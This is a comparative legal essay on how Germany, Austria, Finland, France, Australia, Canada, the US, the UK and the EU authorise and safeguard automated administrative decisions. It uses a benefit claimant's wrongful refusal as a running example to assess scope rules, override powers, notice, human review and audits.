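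Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits full automation only if a legal provision allows it for the decision concerned, and only if the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. A margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether a legal condition is met, which courts review only lightly. Authorities have made little use of the section since parliament added it in 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give notices of the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration among the few examples, and partly blame the restrictive rules. Excluding decisions that involve leeway also doesn't exclude every decision that a fixed-rule program cannot make. For example, a phrase such as "prevailing public interest" gives the authority no leeway, because courts review its meaning in full, but a fixed-rule program cannot apply it.

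German tax law is looser. Under section 155(4) of the Tax Code, the tax office may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. An official steps in if a risk-management program flags the return, under criteria the office keeps secret, or if staff pick it for a random check. Taxpayers can also bring in an official by filling in a special section of the return. Ruth's form had no such section, where a line such as "includes £260 of last year's holiday pay" might have been enough. Authorities working under the general procedure act must also take account of relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss, but that act does not specify how the person should flag them.

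The consequences of automating without permission matter as much as the permission itself. In Germany, scholars think that a decision automated without permission is unlawful but normally still stands, so a person who misses the deadline to challenge it is bound by it. If the decision was also discretionary, it may be void. Austrian law treats a decision without the required approval as void from the start. This protects people who never complain, but people who have relied on an automated award could lose it.

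According to *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025), Finland's 2023 amendments to its procedure act allow only rule-based systems to decide cases without a person, and only where the case needs no individual consideration or an official has already given it. An official could decide whether Ruth's operation justified backdating, and software could then calculate and issue the payment. Machine-learning tools may still assist officials.

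The amendments addressed a problem specific to Finland's constitution, under which each civil servant is personally liable for official acts. The immigration service had proposed making its manager liable for everything its system did. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as formal and artificial, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman objected to a similar arrangement in the tax administration. Agencies must now document who prepares, approves and checks the quality of each automated process, what rules it applies, and how the agency has guarded against discrimination. Employees who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability when they do this work. The Finnish objection also applies with some force to the Australian formula, since an agency head who is treated as having made 50,000 decisions overnight has done nothing that a court or committee could usefully ask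 about.

France allows fully automated decisions on condition that officials can explain them. In 2018 its parliament widened the administration's power to take individual decisions by algorithm alone, and opponents complained that officials would give up their duty to assess each person's situation. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018 because of the safeguards around it. The notice of a decision must disclose that an algorithm made it, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main rules. If the law protects information about how the algorithm works, so that the authority cannot disclose it, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. It also may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone or base a fully automated decision on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Officials must control the system well enough to explain in detail how it treated the individual,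 which rules out systems that rewrite their own rules without officials' approval. The code on relations between the public and the administration requires the notice to disclose the use of an algorithm, and since July 2020 France's data protection act has made a fully automated decision void without this disclosure. The risk of a void decision gives an agency a stronger reason to include the disclosure than a duty to inform alone would.

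### Leaving the scope for later

Two measures from 2026 test how much the requirement means when the legislature permits automation but lets someone else choose the decisions.

In March 2026 the Austrian government published a draft (89/ME) that would allow fully automated decisions across almost the whole administration. In June it sent parliament the *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden* (2026), a bill to amend the general procedure act. epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group that opposes the bill, reported in September that parliament would debate it in the autumn and winter.

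The new section 18a does not specify which decisions may be automated. The highest authority for each subject may choose them by ordinance, and if it has not, the authority that takes the decisions may choose. The matter must be "suitable" given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The government's notes describe high-volume procedures largely fixed by law as the obvious candidates, but they do not rule out discretionary decisions where an authority can set in advance how it will use its discretion. Setting this in advance comes close to adopting the rigid policies that administrative law forbids.

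Australia's NDIS bill, introduced in May 2026, was more specific. Its sections 59B and 59C let the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs to pay or reject claims and to approve plans made under the older planning rules. The minister could extend this power to other provisions by legislative instrument, a rule made under an Act. According to the Parliamentary Library, the government's examples ranged from checking a person's age or residence to decisions about new plans, which set a disabled person's budget. Checking age or residence is largely a matter of applying fixed rules, but an error in a new plan could leave someone without care. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, told a Senate inquiry that the bill would let the agency head automate a broad range of actions, including many types of decision.

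The bill became law in August as Act No. 66 of 2026, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists as in force. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the Senate's amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), includes none on automation. However, one amendment reduces the danger of automated debts by requiring the agency, before recovering money, to tell the participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain its decision.

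Critics object that both measures meet the requirement in form but not in substance. epicenter.works argues that Austria's constitution reserves choices this important for parliament. The bill would spread them among federal ministers, state governments and the councils of some 2,092 municipalities, many of which may be unable to assess the technology. The bill does not exclude asylum or social assistance. A body that stands to save money by automating a decision could also authorise the automation, which is what requiring express authority was meant to prevent. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, wants a person to bear final responsibility and criticises the draft for attributing decisions only to "the authority".

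The governments reply that a legislature cannot know in advance which decisions will be suitable for automation. Australia's explanatory memorandum defends the minister's power as a way to authorise automation "only once the work has been done" to establish that a provision is appropriate for it. The Austrian government similarly points out in its *Vorblatt* (2026), the cover sheet to the March draft, that it cannot assess the risks to personal data until someone has chosen the matters to automate.

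The Austrian government also argues that parliament would set the important conditions itself. An authority would have to be able to trace how the system works and to intervene, run and document a test phase, and keep checking the results. Before the first case began, it would have to publish a list of the matters it automates. Sectoral laws could exclude any subject, and an automated decision would have no legal effect unless an ordinance or law had listed the matter.

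Above all, the person affected could cancel the decision by objecting in writing within two weeks, without giving a reason. The decision would then lapse whether or not it was correct, and only a human official could issue a new one. The Austrian government doubts that stronger protection is possible if automation is to save any work, and considers that this right to object also meets the requirements of Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation.

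This is a much better remedy than Britain or Australia offers. Ruth could ask for a person without first spotting the holiday pay. A bad system would also create more work for the authority, because staff would have to redo by hand each decision that someone objected to. But the remedy helps only people who object within two weeks. An automated decision that breaches the conditions on testing or publication would be unlawful but would still bind anyone who did not object. The authority would have two months to cancel or change a decision on its own initiative, even to the person's disadvantage. The government calls this an emergency brake for errors that affect many cases. It also promises in its notes a plain-language summary with each automated decision, but section 18a does not require one.

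epicenter.works thinks Austria may be alone in Europe in planning automation on so wide and open a basis, and it has asked readers for counterexamples. There are partial ones. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops both of the conditions in Germany's section 35a, although it requires regular checks of the algorithms and a way to get advice and a hearing from a person. In Hungary a government decree can authorise automatic decisions on applications, but only where the case needs no deliberation and nobody has an opposing interest. An applicant then has five days to ask for a full procedure.

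Whether delegation defeats the requirement for express statutory authority depends on how much the parent Act itself settles. Germany's constitution offers a workable test by requiring any Act that lets the government make ordinances to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. The NDIS provisions do better than the Austrian bill on extent, because they concern one scheme and give the choice to a minister instead of the agency. Either house of Australia's parliament can also normally vote down a legislative instrument, although instruments made for joint federal and state schemes can be exempt. The Austrian bill does better on the rights of the person affected.

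The governments' argument about timing is sound, but it justifies only delay. A parliament could name the decisions to be automated in the Act and let the minister start automating each one after publishing test results. Parliament could then choose to automate age checks and leave budgets to officials without having to guess when the software would be ready.

### What an authorising provision should contain

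The laws described here have tried most of the elements that a sound provision needs, though no single one combines them all.

| Element | What the provision should settle | Where to find a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which decisions a computer may take, by section number, and which it may not | Germany's bar on discretion |
| Responsible person | An official, named by position, who approves each version and answers for testing and monitoring | Australia for the name, Finland for the duties |
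| Override | Who may replace the result, on what grounds and until when | Austria's power to intervene and cancel |
| Notice | That a computer decided, which facts and rule it used, and how to reach a person | France, where a missing notice voids the decision |
| Review | A fresh decision by a person on request, followed by the usual appeal | Austria's objection without reasons |
| Audit | Independent tests before launch and at intervals, with published results | The Royal Commission's recommendation 17.2 |

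Rules on scope and review benefit individuals most. For Ruth's housing supplement, the provision might allow a program to decide whether a claimant's earnings are below the limit, but leave decisions on backdating to an official. It could make the director of the office responsible for approving each version of the program, and require every refusal to state the earnings figure used and its source. Any claimant who asked would get a new decision from an official who could accept a payslip as evidence.

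The override power should let an official correct any result that is wrong in law or fact. A power limited to malfunctions would not help Ruth, because her program worked as its designers intended. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also asks drafters to consider whether a person can take the replacement decision to merits review. If the provision doesn't address this, an official's correction might leave someone slightly better off but unable to appeal further.

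An auditor needs access to more than the code. Georgia van Toorn, a researcher quoted by the Parliamentary Library, argues that the modelling, classification rules and training data behind NDIS decisions must also be open to scrutiny. The provision should therefore give the auditor a right to see them, whatever the terms of the supplier's contract.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to set standards for automated decisions across the federal government. In her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she cites the Royal Commission and an aged-care funding algorithm that she says nobody could override for most of a year. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk ones, and give people a right to fast review. As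 a private member's bill, it cannot pass without the government's votes.

Its stated aims cover notice, override and review, and it would replace the patchwork of rules in dozens of separate Acts with one standard. The override would be guaranteed only for high-risk decisions, so someone has to classify them. An official might well rate a £1,200 income test as low-risk arithmetic, which would leave Ruth with a right to review but no guaranteed override. The announcement mentions neither a named responsible official nor an independent auditor, and it leaves open whether an agency would still need parliament's permission for each kind of decision. A general Act can set the rules for notice, review and audit once, but only the Act that creates a benefit can sensibly identify which of its decisions a computer may take.

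## The case for relying on existing powers

Chaney's bill may never pass, and public bodies will go on automating in the meantime. Supporters of relying on existing powers argue that this is usually lawful, because a body with the power to take a decision normally has the power to use software in taking it. They also argue that ordinary administrative law and binding internal rules can protect the people affected.

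### Why a new statute may be unnecessary

Legislatures rarely specify what equipment public bodies may use. No Act had to authorise the telephone or the spreadsheet, because courts have long held that a power to do something covers whatever is reasonably incidental to it. Section 111 of Britain's Local Government Act 1972 makes this rule statutory for local councils, allowing them to do anything that helps them carry out their functions.

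The argument is easy to accept when a computer only supports an official's decision. An official who reads Ruth's claim alongside a computer's summary has used the power that parliament gave, even if the decision is a bad one. The argument is harder to accept for the refusal Ruth received, which no official considered. Supporters can follow the Italian Council of State's reasoning and treat the design of the program as the official's decision, but then whoever approves the program must answer for it as they would for any other decision.

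Courts have also dealt with bad systems without a statute on automation. The Idaho claimants won under the constitutional guarantee of due process, and Ed Bridges won partly under a general equality duty. Bridges had argued that the police needed express authority to scan faces, but the lower court held that their ordinary common-law powers were enough. The Court of Appeal found fault with the force's policies, which left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Tighter policies could fix that without an Act of Parliament.

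Statutes also become outdated. Parliament wrote section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 when benefits computers followed fixed rules, but its wording appears to cover a language model that may give different answers to the same question. A narrow provision can be too restrictive instead. Finland would have to amend its act before a machine-learning tool could decide any case alone, however reliable the tool became. A government can change an internal rule much faster than a statute.

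### Canada's directive

Canada has the most developed internal rule. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, launched the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. It amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including fixed-rule software. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to partial as well as full automation, so it still applies when an official has to click "confirm". The directive does not authorise any decision. A department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and they can check whether the programme has the legal authority it needs.

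The department must also complete an impact assessment when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum: Level I (little or no impact) is up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) above 75%.

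Suppose the system that refused Ruth's claim scores 90 risk points. That is 53%, or Level III, where a person must make the final decision. But if the department earns at least 60 of the mitigation points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15%, to 76.5 points or 45%. That puts the system at Level II, where the computer may refuse claims on its own. The mitigation questions cover such things as consultation, data quality and privacy. Good practice in these areas improves the system, but it doesn't ensure that an official checks Ruth's payslip.

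Departments also score their own systems. The Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower a system's risk score.

The table gives the main requirements at each level from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft that preceded the 2025 amendment. The 2023 text has essentially the same rules on peer review and on who makes the final decision. The adopted wording on notice, explanation and approval may differ from the draft.

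| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice that a system will make or assist the decision | Same as Level I | Notice that also points to a published explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Published account, plus individual reasons with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
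| Peer review, with published findings | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Human decision | None needed; staff check quality and can override | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

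At Level II or above, Ruth's letter would have to give the main factors behind her refusal, such as the income figure. At Level I, the office could publish a general description of the system online, and Ruth would have to work out the reason for her refusal herself.

If a department breaks the rules, the 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to take any measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, and refers to a separate framework of consequences for institutions and individual employees. The 2024 draft dropped this section and relied on closer supervision. A senior official would have to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch, and the Secretariat would monitor departments and publish a yearly summary of their reports. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated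 Decision-Making* (2024) lists increasing and verifying compliance among its aims, which suggests that after five years the Secretariat was not sure departments were complying. Neither text voids a decision because the department skipped the assessment, whereas a French decision is void if the notice fails to disclose the algorithm.

### The American memorandum

No general American statute specifies when a federal agency may let a computer decide. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies whatever tools an agency uses. To make a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. A court can set aside a rule or decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. An agency could put the rules for an automated system through public comment, and people could then hold the agency to those rules. However, the Act exempts general statements of policy and rules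 about benefits from public comment, although other laws restore the requirement for some benefit programmes, such as Medicare.

The main safeguards specific to AI are internal instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance but let it decide most of the content. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using AI that broke its rules, OMB (2024) replied that the Act supported the requirement.

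The current instructions are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They set extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility and detecting benefit fraud. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

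Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these uses or stop them. They must test a system before launch, monitor it, train its operators, and write an impact assessment, which must be reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. They must provide human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected must have timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and an agency may adapt its existing appeals to provide this.

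Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. An official can document that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must report the waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

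M-25-21 would not help Ruth, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It also binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid, so it would not apply to Idaho's budget formula or Nevada's tool for drafting rulings.

### How American agencies have complied

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* from FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. FedScoop also asked 28 agencies about the April deadline for AI risk management. Some had met it, some had reclassified uses or had work left to do, and a few appeared to have missed it (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

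The deadline made some agencies act. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from operation, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. But NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, while its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process.

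Agencies also differ widely in what they count as high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid, applied the label to two of nearly 450 uses. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The health department no longer marked for extra care the few uses it had marked the year before, including a tool from the data company Palantir that its refugee office used to analyse border records about the parents or guardians of separated children. FedScoop could not establish whether the department had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions. Research tools may account for part of the gap, but they hardly explain why the Palantir tool no longer needs the extra checks.

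The federal personnel office is a clearer example of an agency narrowing a rule by interpretation. It advised agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's presumed list includes pre-employment screening, so this advice holds only if the tool's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is, especially when a recruiter has hundreds of applications and a ranked list.

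Human oversight also depends on having staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). OMB can require oversight through a memorandum but cannot fund it that way.

### New Zealand without a common framework

In New Zealand, agencies rely on their own judgement when they automate decisions. The country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how they should do so lawfully and consistently, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). In April 2026 the Minister of Justice asked the Commission, the country's independent law-reform body, to review the government's use of automated decision-making. The Commission expected to begin around the middle of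 the year.

The Commission's president, Mark Hickford, described agencies working out the legal risks separately. He mentioned inconsistency, poor practice, government liability and "unnecessary risk aversion", meaning that agencies avoid useful tools because nobody can tell them whether the tools are lawful. Supporters of relying on existing powers usually present this as the flexible choice, but a cautious department may do nothing if its lawyers are unsure how far those powers go. The Commission wants a coherent legal framework. This could be a statute, although a directive like Canada's would address many of the same complaints.

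### No right to enforce, and no guarantee it will last

The main objection is that the government can withdraw an internal rule and the person affected cannot enforce it. OMB states in a footnote that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. If an agency skips the human review, OMB may intervene, but the claimant needs another legal ground, such as the due process test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

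In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's March 2024 OMB memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with M-25-21. Much survived, and FedScoop describes the old and new definitions of risky uses as relatively similar. But the earlier memorandum required notice (Abiri 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*), while the minimum practices in M-25-21 include no duty to tell people that AI played a part in their case. People who don't know AI was involved have little reason to ask for human review.

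Abiri adds an objection that would hold even if agencies followed every rule. He argues that people accept a decision as rightful when they can recognise who made the rules, understand the reasons and get a credible review, and that accuracy cannot replace these conditions. He wants institutions that the public already treats as authoritative to make the rules for important systems. Canada's consultation with more than 30 groups before its 2023 amendment partly addresses this objection, but consulted groups cannot vote a proposal down.

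Supporters reply that people affected by a decision have rights under general law, and that internal rules add to that law without replacing it. Courts can also hold a public body to its published policy, as the Upper Tribunal did when the Home Office secretly gave trafficking victims a standard 12 months. Protections in legislation can be weakened too, as when Britain's parliament loosened its restrictions on fully automated decisions in its 2025 data law.

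The last reply is weaker than it looks, because repealing an Act requires a public vote, while replacing a memorandum takes only a signature. Relying on general law is also slow. The Idaho claimants waited about five years for a ruling, and few people can manage that long on a reduced care budget. Still, the objection does not show that parliament must approve each kind of automated decision. A short Act could let claimants have a decision set aside if the department broke its own published rules on automation, and leave the department to update those rules.

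### Evidence that would decide the matter

Under the second view, departments will classify their systems honestly even when nobody outside can force them to. An auditor could test this by drawing a random sample of systems that departments rated low, scoring them again without seeing the original answers, and publishing the difference. If most ratings held up, the case for a statute would be much weaker. The wide spread among American agencies is a reason to doubt that most ratings would hold up, although some of the spread is legitimate because agencies do different work.

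Remedies are easier to count. Agencies could publish how many people asked for human review of an AI-assisted decision, how long they waited and how many results changed. If people get prompt corrections without a legal right to them, the lack of that right matters less. Another test is whether protections survive when they become expensive. The Department of Agriculture is a good case to watch, because M-25-21 still requires oversight that a department official says the department cannot sustain.

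## The case for a human decision-maker

The Department of Agriculture official called having a person in the loop "untenable," but "a person in the loop" can refer to three demands. The first is that an official makes every adverse decision after considering the case. The second is that an official can override the system, even if no one does so in a particular case. The third is that a human reviews the decision if the person affected asks.

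The three forms of human involvement take very different amounts of staff time. Suppose the office handling Ruth's claim refuses 10,000 claims, and an official needs 15 minutes to consider one properly. Having an official decide every refusal would take 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one person's working time. If the office instead reviews refusals only on request, one claimant in ten asks, and each review takes half an hour because there is new evidence to read, it needs 500 hours. A power to override takes almost no time until someone uses it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the case. With only that power in place, an official would have to open Ruth's file by chance, while with only a right to review, she would have to complain first.

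### What a person is supposed to add

Supporters of human decisions argue that people can deal with cases nobody planned for. An official might wonder why a part-time cleaner earned so much in one month and phone her. The argument is strong where the law leaves something to judgement, such as backdating. It is weaker for an income limit, as in Ruth's case, where the reconsideration only confirmed the wrong figure. A reviewer can help her only by collecting facts. An office could program its system to pass odd cases to staff, but its designers would have to predict which cases those are.

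Supporters also want somebody to be responsible. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions and leaves a person solely responsible for each one. An official can be questioned, disciplined and, in Finland, prosecuted. But an official who signs 300 refusals a day is responsible for choices that programmers made, and probably can't explain them. Finland now holds people responsible for the automated process instead, so responsibility does not strictly require a person to decide every case. The responsible person does need to be able to stop or correct the system, and Chaney complained that staff could not do this with the aged-care algorithm.

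The remaining argument would hold even if computers made fewer mistakes than officials. Someone who is about to lose their rent money should be able to put their case to a person who can understand it and has to answer. Pasquale's insistence on human reasons rests partly on this idea. But many benefit officials decide from a file and never speak to the claimant. A hurried official who skims Ruth's form shows her no more respect than the software did. She would gain more from talking to a reviewer who would look at her payslip, even if a computer had made the first decision. This argument therefore favours a good review on request over an official's signature on every refusal, at least where the review comes before the money stops.

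### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since May 2018 the main European law on human decisions has been Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The processing can, but need not, include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. European regulators' guidelines give the example of speeding fines issued purely on evidence from speed cameras. Comparing Ruth's pay with the limit would also count.

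Article 22 allows a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Public bodies nearly always need legal authorisation, since a claimant whose rent depends on the decision can hardly consent freely. The legislature therefore has to decide whether to allow automation, which is one reason why Germany and Austria have legislated on it.

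The exceptions also have different safeguards. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the national legislature chooses suitable safeguards, such as Austria's proposed right to object without giving reasons. Decisions using sensitive data, such as health records, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

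If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, quotes the European guidelines, which require human intervention to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

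In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court hearing her case found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

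The Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, calculated a loan applicant's score, the calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have taken any decision. The ruling matters to public bodies that buy scores or share them with each other, because they cannot rely on having an official make the final decision if that official almost always follows the score.

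A claimant relying on the ruling has to prove how officials treat the score, and only the agency can measure that. Courts may look at procedures instead, as Austria's Federal Administrative Court did in September 2025 in a case about the employment service's tool for estimating jobseekers' prospects. According to Shoosmiths, the court gave weight to training that taught advisers to assess independently, routine scrutiny of the results, record-keeping, discussion with the jobseeker, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions. These measures are sensible, but how often advisers changed the result would have been a more direct test.

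In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Ferrari Zumbini expects it to simplify both the GDPR and the AI Act. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. This would help lenders and insurers. It would change little for benefit offices, because the exception they use, for decisions authorised by law, would stay.

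### Britain drops the general ban

Britain kept a near-copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that law with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu explains in a law firm's briefing, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. An organisation may now take significant decisions by computer alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including a public body's need to carry out its tasks. But it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

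The general rule has moved from a person taking the decision to a person reviewing it on request. Shoosmiths points out that public bodies used to have a reason to design an official into the process, because doing so took them outside the ban, and that this reason has now mostly gone.

The restriction on solely automated decisions remains for those that use sensitive data, which covers much of the benefits system. For a computer alone to decide a claim for Personal Independence Payment, which depends on the applicant's health, DWP would need the applicant's explicit consent to the use of all the data or, more realistically, both a law requiring or authorising the decision and a substantial public interest. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 probably authorises it.

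Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve, declaring that particular cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A government could therefore declare a brief check to be enough. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not entirely automated if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it.

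Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its reading of the new test in March 2026. In the draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
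- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should review every decision before anyone applies it to the individual. Spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases would go unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Italy's Council of State took almost the opposite approach when it located the human choice in the design. The two approaches can be reconciled, because the Italian judges wanted to know which rule they could review, and the ICO wants to know whether anybody considered the individual. An organisation cannot meet the ICO's test just by calling its tool decision support. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the regulator examined recruitment software, many employers described their tools that way although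 there was often no meaningful human involvement.

The draft has a serious gap for people in Ruth's position. The ICO thinks a system takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that a person has set. Its example is a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. On that reading, a program that compares £1,340 with £1,200 has arguably not taken a decision, and Ruth has no data protection right to human intervention. Yet the same draft lists refusing a benefit among decisions with a legal effect, and its worked example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling. The final version should deal with benefit rules explicitly, because working out what someone earned is much harder than checking which card they have, and most mistakes in benefit claims happen at that step.

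If the new rules do cover Ruth, they would give her considerable protection. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft, her letter should identify the factors that contributed to the decision and say whether data from another organisation influenced it. That would point her to the tax record. The reviewer should consider any new evidence she sends as well as the data the system used, and the office should normally respond within a month. The ICO regards regular changes to decisions by reviewers as a sign that the system may be faulty.

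DWP already does some of this. A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the department tells people when it has made an automated decision and how to ask for a human review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

The draft is not yet settled law. ICO's consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final guidance was due that summer, with a statutory code of practice to follow no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. The Information Commission took over from ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, it still described its products on the subject as "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.

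### The EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions about people whatever the technology, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. The Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

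A supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The authority using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell those affected that it is using the system. Anyone who receives a decision based on the output and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

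The Act therefore guarantees the power to override, but leaves who takes each decision to the GDPR and national law. An authority could meet the oversight duty with a few well-trained staff who watch the system and can step in. The duty would not help Ruth, because the Act, like the American memorandum, does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

The EU's 2024 AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its human oversight duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both supported that date in March 2026. The 2024 text gives authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Many of the systems that now decide European benefits will therefore run for several more years before these duties apply to them.

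### Automating only the approvals

A public body can let a computer approve the easy cases and send everything else to an official. A person then makes every adverse decision, and the body can still save most of the work.

Canada's immigration department has automated part of the approval process for visitor visas since 2018, starting with online applications from China and India. In 2022 it extended the method to all visitor visa applications from abroad. By the department's account, a model built partly on officers' past decisions identifies routine applications and approves the applicants' eligibility, which includes whether they are likely to leave Canada on time. An officer still checks for criminal or security problems before issuing the visa. For all other applications, an officer also assesses eligibility. The system does not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

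This would have helped Ruth, because the program could not have approved a claim with £1,340 in the income field. Her file would have gone to an official, who could have asked for a payslip. A British office that worked this way would still have to offer the new safeguards to the people it approved, because Article 22A covers any legal effect, good or bad. The parallel rules for the police cover only adverse effects.

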